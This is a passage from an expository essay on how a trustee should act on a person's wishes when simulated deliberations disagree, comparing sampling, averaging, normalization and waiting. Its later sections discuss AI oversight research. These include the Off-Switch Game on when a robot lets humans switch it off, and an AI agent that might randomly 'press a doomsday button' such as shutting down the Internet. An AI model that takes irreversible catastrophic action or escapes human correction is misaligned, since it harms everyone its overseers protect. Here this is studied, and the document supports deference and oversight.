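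Some other lotteries do less damage. Brandt describes maximal lotteries, whose odds are set so that no other option or lottery would win an average majority against them. If one plan beats every other head-to-head, it gets all the probability, so Maya's trustee would choose C. In the earlier example where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the maximal lottery gives the plans chances of 34%, 32% and 34%. A trustee using this rule would draw lots only when no plan beat all the others.

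However, a maximal lottery gives up much of what made sampling attractive. Wild land has no chance of being chosen despite its 45 runs, and by Gibbard's theorem the rule can't be strategy-proof. It can also miss a compromise. If 51 runs rank one extreme first, 49 rank the opposite extreme first, and all 100 rank a compromise second, the extreme with 51 runs is certain to win.

### One draw or many

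So far the trustee has made one decision and drawn one run. Looking after land involves many decisions, and drawing a new run for each makes the problem much worse.

Suppose the trustee must decide this spring whether to cut a road through the woods, and in the fall whether to apply for protected status. Only the homes would need the road. If the trustee samples a new deliberation for each decision, the two decisions will serve different plans 63.5% of the time. The trustee might cut the road and then protect what is left of the woods, an outcome no simulated Maya wanted.

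Fresh draws also stop giving verdicts their proportional weight when some plans are harder to undo than others. If the trustee draws a new run every year and acts on it, there is an 88% chance that B will come up at least once within five years, and the houses will then stay built whatever later runs favor. Although A is the most common verdict, the woods survive untouched only if all five draws favor it, which happens less than 2% of the time.

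Rare verdicts become dangerous in the same way. Imagine that two of the 100 runs end with Maya selling the land to a gravel company, which the other 98 would find appalling. One draw has a 2% chance of selecting the quarry. The chance that it comes up at least once in 100 draws is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

It is already about even after 35 draws.

Ecoffet and Lehman call their version of this the doomsday button. They imagine an AI agent with a tiny credence, 0.1% in their example, in a moral theory opposed to all technology. The theory strongly favors an action that nearly all the others condemn, such as shutting down the entire Internet forever. Under any voting system that uses chance and weights theories in proportion to their credence, the agent has some probability of pressing the button. An agent that draws a theory at every step will almost certainly press it eventually. At 0.1% a step,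 the chance is 63% within 1,000 steps.

They consider having the agent draw only once, before deployment, and choose a complete policy for everything it will do. They doubt this would work in practice. Many teams might deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and an agent would have to draw again whenever a designer changed the credences, creating another chance of disaster.

### Keeping to one draw

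A single trustee can deal with some of this by committing to the run it draws as well as the verdict. A run's evaluation ranks all the plans, so the same simulated Maya can settle later questions. If she chose homes and the county then forbids them, the trustee looks up her second choice, C. The road and the application for protected status then serve the same plan, and the chance of a quarry stays at 2% however many decisions follow.

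The trustee can also take account of new evidence about Maya without drawing again. To do this, the trustee lays the three verdicts along a scale from 0 to 100, with A covering 0 to 45, B covering 45 to 80 and C covering 80 to 100, and draws one random number to keep permanently. Suppose the number is 62, which selects B. If new letters later raise A's share to 50 and lower B's to 30, B covers 50 to 80 and the decision stands. Only a number between 45 and 50 would have changed the plan, so the chance of a change is 5%. A fresh draw would change it 63% of the time.

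Sampling one deliberation at random doesn't help when there are many agents. If 100 trustees each independently had a 2% chance of drawing something irreversible and terrible, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. Agents that all work for one person could share a random number, but separate teams may have no way to arrange this.

It is also unclear why the trustee should keep to a bad draw. Suppose the number selects the quarry. Maya is still just as appalled by it in the other 98 runs, and if the trustee preferred the lottery to the quarry beforehand, it has the same reason to prefer a new lottery now. In the kidney case, the doctor has to respect the coin toss because the winner would otherwise have a complaint. If possible selves have no claims, nobody has a complaint when the trustee draws again. A commitment to the first draw would need another basis, such as an instruction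 in Maya's will.

### Leaving out rare verdicts

The trustee could ignore any verdict reached in fewer than, for example, 5% of the runs, much as programs that sample a language model's next word often exclude the least likely words. This removes the quarry. But if the list includes ten versions of the wild-land plan, each gets about 4.5% of the runs, and the trustee throws out all ten. Homes then have a 64% chance and the mixed plan has 36%. The cutoff therefore makes the result depend on how many versions of a plan are listed, a problem that sampling had avoided.

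The cutoff also removes verdicts for being rare, which isn't really what is wrong with the quarry. It would keep a verdict reached in 6% of the runs even if the simulated person thought it a catastrophe in the other 94%, but remove a harmless, unusual idea reached in 2%. The trustee could instead exclude plans that the person finds unacceptable in most runs, but it would then need to look at the scores of losing plans. It would also have to choose the test carefully, because excluding every plan that scores zero in more than half of the runs would eliminate A, the most common verdict.

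### Dividing in proportion

The trustee may not need a lottery for something it can divide. Brandt points out that the probabilities can also serve as shares of time or of a budget. If Maya left $100,000 along with the land, the trustee could spend $45,000 on wild places, $35,000 on housing and $20,000 on projects that combine the two. A verdict reached in 2% of the runs would be certain to control $2,000, which is usually much less dangerous than a 2% chance of controlling everything.

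Land is harder to divide. If Maya has 100 acres, the trustee could keep 45 wild, build homes on 35 and use the other 20 for a mixture. Whether this is better than a draw depends on how the value of each use changes with its size. If the value of each use is proportional to its acreage, each run is certain to get the value it would have expected from the draw. The average is again 5.03, and every run would still prefer the compromise, C, on all 100 acres.

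If the first few acres matter most, perhaps because a small wood is enough for a quiet walk, dividing the land is better than drawing lots for it. But if Maya loved the woods because of a pair of owls that need 60 acres, 45 acres would not support them, and a 45% chance of saving the whole wood could be worth more to her. Taking turns wouldn't work either, because the trustee could leave the land wild for some years before building on it, but couldn't restore the old wood afterward.

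## Averaging the runs' evaluations

The averaging rule averages the runs' scores and selects C, the mixture of woods and homes. Dividing Maya's land in proportion to the verdicts is also a kind of averaging, but it uses the verdicts instead of the scores.

### Scores, amounts and priorities

The result depends on what the trustee averages. Suppose it must also decide how much of Maya's savings to give to charity. Half of the runs recommend giving away everything, and the other half recommend leaving it all to her sister. The average gift is half of the savings, which no run recommends.

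Half might still be a sensible compromise, but the amounts alone don't show whether it is. Perhaps the generous Mayas want to pay for a clinic that costs all the money, and the others want to buy their sister a house that also costs all of it. Half would then pay for neither, and the scores might look like this:

| Runs | Give everything | Give half | Give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous half | 10 | 2 | 0 |
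| Other half | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Averaging the scores puts the half gift last. If both groups had given it a 7, it would have come first. A trustee that averages the amounts gives half in either case.

The trustee could also average the priorities behind the scores. Suppose each run rates every plan for wildlife and for housing, then combines the two ratings, weighted by its priorities. One plan rates 9 for wildlife and 1 for housing, and another rates 4 for both. A run that gives all the weight to wildlife scores the plans 9 and 4, and one that gives it all to housing scores them 1 and 4. The average scores are 5 and 4, so the first plan wins.

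Averaging the priorities describes a Maya who cares equally about wildlife and housing. If she takes the ordinary average of the two ratings, she also scores the plans 5 and 4, so the trustee's choice of method makes no difference. But she may think that neither good is worth much without the other, and so multiply the ratings and take the square root. She then scores the plans 3 and 4 and prefers the second. No run produced a Maya with equal priorities, so the trustee has to guess how she would combine her ratings, whereas averaging the runs' scores uses only judgments that the runs made.

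### Treating the runs as possibilities

An average of scores reflects how strongly each run prefers one plan to another. When 51 runs slightly prefer a plan and 49 think it betrays everything Maya cared about, the plan gets a lower average score than the alternative. Averaging can also select a compromise like C, which few runs rank first.

The rule also appeals to anyone who accepts ordinary decision theory. If each run shows one thing that Maya might value, and the share of runs that show it is the probability that she values it, then a plan's average score is its expected value. The trustee would use the same kind of calculation to decide whether to insure the land against fire.

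Some philosophers apply this idea to people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They use the word choiceworthiness for the strength of a person's reasons to choose an option, according to a given theory. The expected choiceworthiness of an option x is:

EC(x) = P(T₁) × c₁(x) + P(T₂) × c₂(x) + …

P(T₁) is the person's confidence in the first theory, and c₁(x) is the choiceworthiness of x according to that theory. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who is 40% confident in an impartial morality and 60% confident that family comes first. On the impartial view, giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to family is worth 10. On the other view, the charity is worth 40 and family 60. The expected values are:

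- Charity: 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424
- Family: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40

The winner should give to the charity, even though the theory that favors it is the less likely one.

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this rule in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). One of their main arguments is an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where people consider both how likely each possibility is and how much it matters. For example, people wear seatbelts on trips that will almost certainly end safely. It would be odd to treat uncertainty about values differently without a special reason.

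One objection is that the rule leaves people almost no freedom. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, imagine someone who can save five strangers from a runaway trolley by putting their own legs in its path. Most people would call this admirable but optional. But under the rule, both choices are acceptable only if their expected values are exactly equal. Kaczmarek and Lloyd suggest giving each option two numbers, for how strongly the reasons for it require the person to choose it and how strongly they justify choosing it. If saving the strangers has a requiring strength of 5 and keeping one's legs has a justifying strength of 10, the person may do either.

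Similarly, some simulated Mayas might conclude that building homes would be generous but that they are free to keep the woods. A single score for each plan can't represent this judgment.

The analogy also fits some kinds of spread better than others. If the runs differ because the trustee doesn't know enough about Maya, the share of runs with each result can serve as the probability of a fact about her. But if they differ because of path dependence, there may be no such fact, and the trustee needs another reason to average.

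### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered a reason that doesn't depend on one run being right. His theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), is about a group of people and an observer who judges what is best for the group. Applied to the runs and the trustee, it makes three assumptions:

- Each run's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility. The run can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never go in a circle, no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed, and mixing the same third lottery into two others doesn't change which of them it prefers.
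- The trustee's own preferences between lotteries obey the same axioms.
- If every run is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the trustee.

It follows that the trustee's utility for any lottery p is a weighted sum of the runs' utilities, plus a constant:

U(p) = α₁U₁(p) + α₂U₂(p) + … + αₙUₙ(p) + β

In outline, the proof starts from the last assumption, which implies that the trustee's utility for a lottery can depend only on the scores the runs give it. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each run's score for the coin toss is halfway between its scores for the two lotteries, and the trustee's utility must also be halfway between its utilities for the two. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. Only a weighted sum of the runs' scores plus a constant always behaves this way, so the trustee's utility must have that form.

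Harsanyi used the third assumption, according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. It allows some weights to be zero or negative. Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey’s Aggregation Theorem*, states a version with the stronger assumption that the trustee must prefer a lottery if at least one run prefers it and no run prefers the alternative. This makes every weight positive.

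The mathematics doesn't require the utilities to belong to different people. The online essay *A fungibility theorem* applies a result of this kind to one person's several values, and concludes that the person should maximize the expectation of a weighted sum of them. The assumptions also don't have to hold perfectly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the trustee violates the unanimity conditions only by a limited amount, its utility differs from some weighted sum by at most half that amount.

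However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Weights of 45, 35 and 20 for Maya's three groups of runs seem natural, but weights of 98, 1 and 1 also satisfy it, and they select A. The theorem therefore supports adding up the scores in some proportion, but not the specific weights the averaging rule needs.

The assumption about lotteries is also strong. Maya violates it if she likes to choose between plans by tossing a coin for the sake of a balanced result, as in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, drops the requirement that every pair of lotteries be comparable, but then obtains a set of weighted sums instead of one.

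Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that the economist Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's results hardly relevant to ethics. One reason for doubt is that the utilities come from choices between gambles. If the simulated Maya in one run scores A at 10, B at 0 and C at 6, she is indifferent between C and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. If she dislikes gambling, she might give C a high score for that reason, even if she feels only lukewarm about it.

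### Averaging guesses about facts

Psychologists have found that people can improve a guess by averaging it with a second guess of their own. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), with 471 students who guessed again immediately and 140 who waited three weeks. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

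| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average beat both guesses every time, although the second guesses were worse than the first. Suppose the true figure is 32% and someone guesses 20% and then 50%. The average, 35%, is much closer than either guess. If both guesses are too high, the average beats only the worse one. But its squared error is never larger than the mean of the two guesses' squared errors, so on average it beats picking one of them at random, unless they are identical.

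Averaging reduced the squared error by only 8% to 18% compared with the first guess, whereas averaging two unbiased guesses with independent errors of the same size would have halved it. People evidently repeat most of their mistakes. Waiting three weeks should make the second guess more independent, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In the original experiment, the delay significantly increased the gain over the first guess but not the gain over the second, and Steegen and colleagues found the reverse.

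*On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom* reports experiments in which people also made their estimates more accurate by averaging them with estimates they made from another person's point of view. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, averaging an observer's repeated decisions improved accuracy in judging whether two photographs show the same face.

All of these tasks have right answers. The share of airports doesn't depend on what anyone guesses, and averaging helps if the guesses scatter around the true share. But averaging "give everything" and "give nothing" gets closer to the truth only if Maya has a settled view somewhere in between.

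The scores in Maya's table don't look like scattered guesses at fixed values. If A's true score were 4.5, we would expect many runs to give it a 4 or a 5, but every run gives it either 10 or 0. So the experiments offer little support for averaging her scores, though they would be relevant to a factual question within a run, such as how often the stream floods.

### Scores on different scales

The averaging rule needs a 7 in one run to be as strong as a 7 in another, and nothing in a run's preferences guarantees this. If the trustee multiplies all of a run's scores by 2.5, the run still ranks every plan and every lottery exactly as before. The numbers describe the same Maya equally well. But if the trustee does this to the 45 runs that favor wild land, the averages change:

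| Scores | A: keep it wild | B: build homes | C: some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Maya's table | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.15 |
| First group multiplied by 2.5 | 11.25 | 4.5 | 11.20 |

Plan A now narrowly wins. Adding a constant to all of a run's scores would not change the ranking, because it would raise every plan's average by the same amount. Makins says that a rule whose recommendation depends on an arbitrary choice of scale gives no recommendation at all, and calls this difficulty the scale problem.

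Gustafsson compares the missing information to an exchange rate. People can convert dollars into euros without a third, universal currency, but they need a rate. Moral theories typically don't come with such a rate, and neither do separate runs. The trustee is even worse off if it knows only which plan each run prefers, because those comparisons may not reveal the average.

### Range and variance

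One response is normalization, a fixed procedure that puts every run on a common scale. Range normalization rescales each run's scores so that the gap between its best and worst plans is the same for every run. In Maya's table the gap is already 10 in every run, so C wins as before. Multiplying one group's scores by 2.5 no longer affects the result, because the procedure undoes it.

Variance normalization equalizes the variance, which is the average squared distance of a run's scores from their mean. The trustee subtracts the run's mean from each of its scores and divides the result by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. This also keeps C:

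| Number of runs | Standard deviation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4.11 | 1.14 | −1.30 | 0.16 |
| 35 | 4.19 | −1.35 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 4.08 | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Average | | −0.21 | −0.22 | 0.43 |

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer normalizing by variance, mainly because they want theories to have an "equal say" in what a person does when the person is equally confident in them. Their objection to normalizing by range concerns theories that sort nearly all acts into two classes. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism, with ten billion happy lives as the best outcome and ten billion lives of agony as the worst, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer at the door asks about her family.

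The gap between lying and not lying is the ban's whole range of scores. Range normalization therefore makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony, so Sophie has to tell the murderer the truth. Variance normalization gives the ban less influence, because scores that cluster at two extremes have a large variance relative to their range.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a geometric argument. With two options, each theory's scores are a point on a graph, and theories that are indifferent between the options lie on a diagonal line. An indifferent theory has no influence on the decision, so a theory's distance from the line is a natural measure of its influence. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, and the same is true with more options. But this relies on straight-line distance. If distance is the largest gap along any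 one axis, the same argument leads to range normalization.

Their other argument treats theories as voters. If we are completely uncertain how a person's confidence will be divided among the theories, a tiny increase in confidence in one theory should improve the expected result by that theory's standard, and the improvement should be the same size for every theory. They prove that only variance normalization meets this condition consistently.

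Both methods make the decision depend on plans that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a toxic waste dump to Maya's list. The runs that favor wild land rate the dump no worse than homes, since either would destroy the woods, but the other runs rate it much worse than anything else.

| Number of runs | A | B | C | Waste dump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 10 | 7 | −20 |
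| 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | −20 |

The range is still 10 for the first group but is now 30 for the others. Range normalization therefore gives the other groups' preferences among A, B and C a third of their previous weight relative to the first group's, and A now beats C by 0.817 to 0.785 on a scale from 0 to 1. Variance normalization also switches from C to A. Without normalization, C still averages 7.15.

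*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a researcher who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, describes this as a general limitation. A normalization that follows unanimous preferences must either be sensitive to irrelevant options or let one set of values decide everything. The post also says that the search failed in a certain sense, because no normalization was clearly the best.

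When only two plans are on the list, either method gives every run the same gap between them, so averaging becomes a majority vote. The 51 runs with a slight preference then outvote the 49 in which the person feels betrayed, and the trustee ignores the strength of preferences, which averaging was attractive for capturing. Gustafsson points out that both methods also fail in the case of the unread letters, where they select the bold plan over the cautious one. Majority voting also means that a trustee that decides between pairs of plans one after another can choose a second plan over the first, a third over the second, and then the first over the third.

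Cotton-Barratt and colleagues know about the circles and propose to normalize over all the options a person might ever face, weighted by how likely each one seemed before the person had any evidence. The land could then matter more to Maya in one run than in another. But the trustee would have to know how each simulated Maya compares woods and homes with everything else in life, including illness, friendship and war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that this is hard in practice, since they want a standard of correctness rather than a usable procedure. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on the probabilities they started with.

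### Extreme evaluations

If the trustee doesn't normalize the scores, a single run can determine what happens to the land. Suppose one of the 45 wild-land runs becomes convinced that the woods are sacred and scores B and C at −1,000. Even though the other 99 runs haven't changed, the average for C falls from 7.15 to −2.91 and the average for B falls to −5.5, so A wins with 4.5.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a more extreme case. Someone is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and puts their remaining confidence in a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, this one-in-a-million doubt about utilitarianism means the person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

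Makins observes that this problem and the rule's sensitivity to stakes have the same source. The sum that makes wearing a seatbelt the better choice for a driver also gives the sacred woods their influence. So one can't remove the extreme cases without changing other results.

One might accept the result. If there is a 1% chance that homes would violate what Maya held sacred, perhaps the trustee should leave the woods alone. But a score of −1,000 may reflect how the simulator expresses her values more than the values themselves. Some simulated Mayas may talk more dramatically than others, and a misplaced decimal point could determine the decision. Such an error hardly affects the mode rule, which ignores the size of the scores.

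Limiting the scores would reduce the influence of an extreme run, and the scale from 0 to 10 in Maya's table already does this. The trustee could also use each plan's median, the middle score when all 100 are put in order. The medians are 0 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C, and one extreme run wouldn't change them. But both methods would treat a real catastrophe much like a disappointment. In the case where the runs split 51 to 49, the medians always match the scores of the 51.

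### Comparing Maya with herself

Economists have long doubted that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Comparing preference strength across runs is easier, because all the runs start from the same person.

Makins uses a similar advantage in handling moral uncertainty. Makins would ask how much the person would want an option, supposing a moral theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Makins argues that the answers already share a scale because they are all one person's desires. They may also be less extreme, since a person can suppose that a fanatical theory is true without wanting to sacrifice everything else to obey it. If the person does have extreme desires under that supposition, Makins sees no obvious reason why those desires shouldn't have a large effect.

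The philosopher Richard Bradley holds that such comparisons are confused because a supposition is a standpoint from which a person evaluates things, and we can compare two options only from the same standpoint. Makins replies that we compare beliefs across suppositions all the time. It makes sense to ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. Bradley himself also says that he might want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is rainy, which seems to compare desires across suppositions.

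To apply this to the land, the trustee would ask Maya, as she was when she signed the will, how much she would want the woods left alone if she came to care mainly about wildlife. This gives one scale, but it has Maya judge how strong her preferences would be after reflection before she has done the reflecting. If reflection leads somewhere she can't yet understand, as in Yudkowsky's long-distance cases, she may have no idea how strongly she would feel.

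The trustee could instead look for something that matters equally in every run. Suppose all the simulated Mayas dislike toothache equally, but the wild-land runs would put up with 25 days of it to get their best plan instead of their worst, and the other runs would put up with only 10. The trustee should then multiply the wild-land runs' scores by 2.5, and A wins. Since all the runs have the same memories and most of the same habits, a common measure should be easier to find for them than for strangers.

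But a year of reflection could change how much a toothache matters to her. A Maya who has become an ascetic might accept 25 days of pain without wanting the woods any more than the others do. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show this with two versions of utilitarianism, one concerned with total well-being and the other with average well-being. If the two are scaled to match for a world with one person, the total version dominates nearly every real decision about population, but if they are scaled to match for a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average version dominates. One person's runs are probably easier to compare than two people are, but the trustee would still want to try several measures and see whether C wins on all of them.

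### The values Maya might have had

Even if the scores were comparable, the average would depend on which runs the trustee includes. The trustee has started every run from Maya as she was when she signed the will. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013), Brian Tomasik considers going back much further. A person's moral views depend on genes, culture and experience, so the same person would have had different views with a different upbringing. Tomasik asks whether we should therefore move toward the views we might have had.

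Suppose the trustee starts the runs from Maya at age ten, and in most of them she grows up in a crowded city apartment. Perhaps 5 runs now end with the evaluation that favors wild land, 80 with the one that favors homes and 15 with the one that favors a mixture. The averages become 0.5 for A, 8.75 for B and 7.4 for C, so the trustee builds homes. In Tomasik's experience, people's moral views rarely change much after about age 25. If so, the results of runs that start in childhood will depend heavily on which ideas Maya meets first, and runs that start later may change little of what she already believes.

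Tomasik also discusses trying many starting points and methods of reflection, discarding the views that don't survive, and weighting the rest by how often they occur. The weights would depend on the setup. Among arbitrary possible minds, those that want to increase suffering might be about as common as those that want to reduce it. Among minds weighted by how often they evolve, most would want to reduce it, since norms against causing suffering are useful to a wide range of societies. The shares of 45, 35 and 20 likewise depend on where the trustee began and what it showed the simulated Mayas.

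Tomasik doesn't think that knowing this obliges anyone to average. Nobody could have values at all without some particular genes and experiences, so their influence isn't necessarily a bias to correct. People may choose to give weight to the values they could have had, or they may keep their own and compromise with others only because cooperation is useful. Maya can know that she loves the woods because she grew up beside them and still not want the trustee to count the Maya who grew up in the city.

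## Leaving the matter open where the runs disagree

The mode, sampling and averaging rules all have the trustee make a lasting change to Maya's land. On the remaining view, the disagreement between her runs is a reason not to choose for her, at least not yet. The trustee should keep all three plans open and leave the decision to Maya if she can still make it.

### Steering and preventing

Yudkowsky gave similar advice in 2004. Where humankind's future choices show a lot of spread, he wanted the AI to "leave options open, waiting for our decision." He was writing about humankind as a whole, but the advice also applies to one person whose runs disagree.

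Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be able to act in some cases even when the runs disagreed. He proposed that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. A fairly weak consensus is enough to rule out one specific disaster, because nearly every other future remains possible, but steering people into one specific future needs a much stronger consensus because it closes off all the others.

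Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

If spread and muddle became too great, he wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. The failure would then be visible and safe.

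Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demotes his rules about agreement and influence to features of a pleasant world to live in, which the AI's starting design should include only if they don't make that design too hard to change. If every large change requires nearly everyone to agree, people may never replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. This worry is about rewriting the AI's own rules, so it hardly applies to a trustee that uses the asymmetry to look after some land.

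### Two thresholds

Yudkowsky gives no numbers. A simple version for the trustee could use two thresholds:

- It makes a plan permanent only if at least 90% of the runs choose that plan.
- It refuses to make a plan permanent, and tries to stop anyone else from doing so, if at least 20% of the runs score the plan at 0 or below.

| Plan | Runs that choose it | Runs that score it 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
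| A: keep it wild | 45 | 55 | Blocked |
| B: build homes | 35 | 45 | Blocked |
| C: some of each | 20 | 0 | Neither required nor blocked |

So the trustee neither builds homes nor signs the woods over to a charity that could never release them. C is safe from the veto but far short of 90%, so the trustee waits. The rule also prevents the quarry, which the simulated person finds appalling in 98 runs.

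One way to choose the thresholds is to compare what the trustee gains by being right with what it loses by being wrong. Say an action gains g over leaving things alone if it is right and loses l if it is wrong, and p is the share of runs in which it is right. On average, the action is worth taking if:

p × g > (1 − p) × l, which means p > l / (g + l)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the trustee should act only if the person judges the action right in more than 90% of the runs. With the same figures, the trustee should stop someone else from taking the action if the person judges it wrong in more than 10% of the runs, assuming that stopping them has no downside. Yudkowsky's asymmetry therefore needs no special principle, because it follows from averaging whenever mistakes do more harm than successes do good.

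By the same calculation, the asymmetry should reverse when holding back would do much more harm than acting. If a flood will destroy the woods unless the trustee digs a ditch this week, support from a modest share of the runs is enough to justify digging.

But the calculation compares gains and losses across runs, which was the main difficulty with averaging. Without that comparison, the thresholds are a matter of judgment, and the result for Maya depends on them. If a veto requires 50 runs instead of 20, the rule still blocks A but no longer blocks B.

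The line between steering and preventing is also not always clear. "Never let anyone build here" is worded as a prevention, but on Yudkowsky's account it would count as steering, because it leaves only one of Maya's three plans and so forces the future into a narrow range. How narrow the range seems depends on how the plans are listed. If the list has ten versions of the wild-land plan, the same ban leaves ten plans out of twelve and looks like a mild restriction.

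### What waiting is worth

Until now we have assumed that Maya is dead, so the trustee can't wait for her to decide. Suppose instead that she fell into a coma after signing the land over, and her doctors expect her to wake up. When she does, she will take her year of reflection. The trustee expects her to reach the three evaluations with the same probabilities as in the runs, and whichever one she reaches will really be hers.

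| Evaluation she reaches | Chance | Score if the trustee chooses C now | Score if she chooses later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors A | 45% | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Favors B | 35% | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Favors C | 20% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 7.15 | 10 | 2.85 |

Waiting is worth 2.85 points more than choosing C now, even though C is the best plan the trustee can pick by itself. No row shows a loss from waiting, so someone who refuses to compare scores across runs can still agree that waiting is better, as long as the delay itself does no harm.

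The 2.85 is an upper limit. If each year of delay lowers the score by half a point on every evaluation, waiting stops being worthwhile after 5.7 years, even if Maya is certain to wake. If she has a 10% chance of waking in the next year, the expected gain from waiting that year is 0.285, less than the half point lost.

Waiting for information can be worthwhile even if Maya is dead. For example, her sister might be coming home next month and be able to say whether Maya's values were those of the 45 wild-land runs. If they were, the trustee chooses A, which scores 10. If they weren't, the trustee chooses B, which averages 8.18 across the other 55 runs, compared with 8.09 for C. The average score with the sister's answer is 9, a gain of 1.85 over choosing C now and about two-thirds of the gain from Maya's full recovery.

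These gains depend on the trustee learning something about Maya. Waiting gains nothing if the runs differ only through accidents, such as whether the letter or the walk comes first, and all three evaluations remain equally hers whatever she decides. Her decision is then just a 101st run, and C still averages 7.15 afterward. If the trustee has to follow her decision anyway, the result is the same as drawing a run at random, which averages 5.03.

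*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a similar calculation to study when an AI has a reason to let people overrule it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once or first give a human the chance to switch it off. The robot has a positive incentive to give the human that chance if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is somewhat rational.

For example, suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a human who always knows which case it is raises this to 5, because the human switches the robot off in the bad case. If the human makes the wrong call 30% of the time, deferring is still worth 2.6. At 40% it is worth only 1.8, and the robot does better by acting alone.

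Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result for humans who are only roughly rational. The robot will reliably remain under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want. A trustee that replaced Maya's 100 runs with one best guess would lose this reason to consult her. Even a trustee that tracked its uncertainty would lose that reason if it concluded that she had nothing left to tell it.

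### When there may be no preference to find

The trustee might have a reason to hold back even if it has nothing left to learn, because Maya's preference between woods and homes may be incomplete. If so, she has no preference between them to carry out, and the trustee would supply one by choosing.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war wouldn't settle the matter, so the two options aren't tied. Wang argues that an AI built to maximize a single score can't represent the student's situation, because any two options either have equal scores or one scores higher.

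Wang's tentative solution resembles the trustee's table. An AI would contain many scoring models, each weighing the AI's goals in a slightly different but permissible way. The AI prefers an option if every model scores it highest, and treats the choice as hard if the models conflict. By this test, every choice between two of Maya's plans is hard.

But requiring every run to agree seems too strict for simulated deliberations. The two runs that end with a quarry would make even the choice between a quarry and the woods hard. Each of Wang's models represents a permissible way to weigh the goals, whereas a strange run may result from a flaw in the simulator. The trustee would have to decide which runs to count, or allow a few to disagree.

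Spread is also only weak evidence that a preference is incomplete. Wang points out that an AI's probabilities can be evenly divided because it is uncertain or because the options are equally good, so an even division doesn't identify a hard choice. Maya's split of 45, 35 and 20 could likewise come from the trustee's ignorance of her. Each simulated Maya ends with a definite ranking, so if there is an incomplete preference, it belongs to Maya before she has reflected.

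The trustee could learn more by letting runs end without a verdict. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested a similar option with real people. They asked 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group had to choose a patient, and the other could also leave the decision to a coin flip.

| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
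|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people who had to choose | 751 answers (83%) | 149 (17%) | |
| 62 people who could ask for a coin flip | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If the people who wanted a coin flip had thought the patients equal, dividing their answers evenly should reproduce the first group's results. Doing so gives the less popular patient 23%, compared with 17% in the first group. Leaving those answers out gives 11%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have wanted a coin flip must have favored the more popular patient about 70% of the time when they had to choose.

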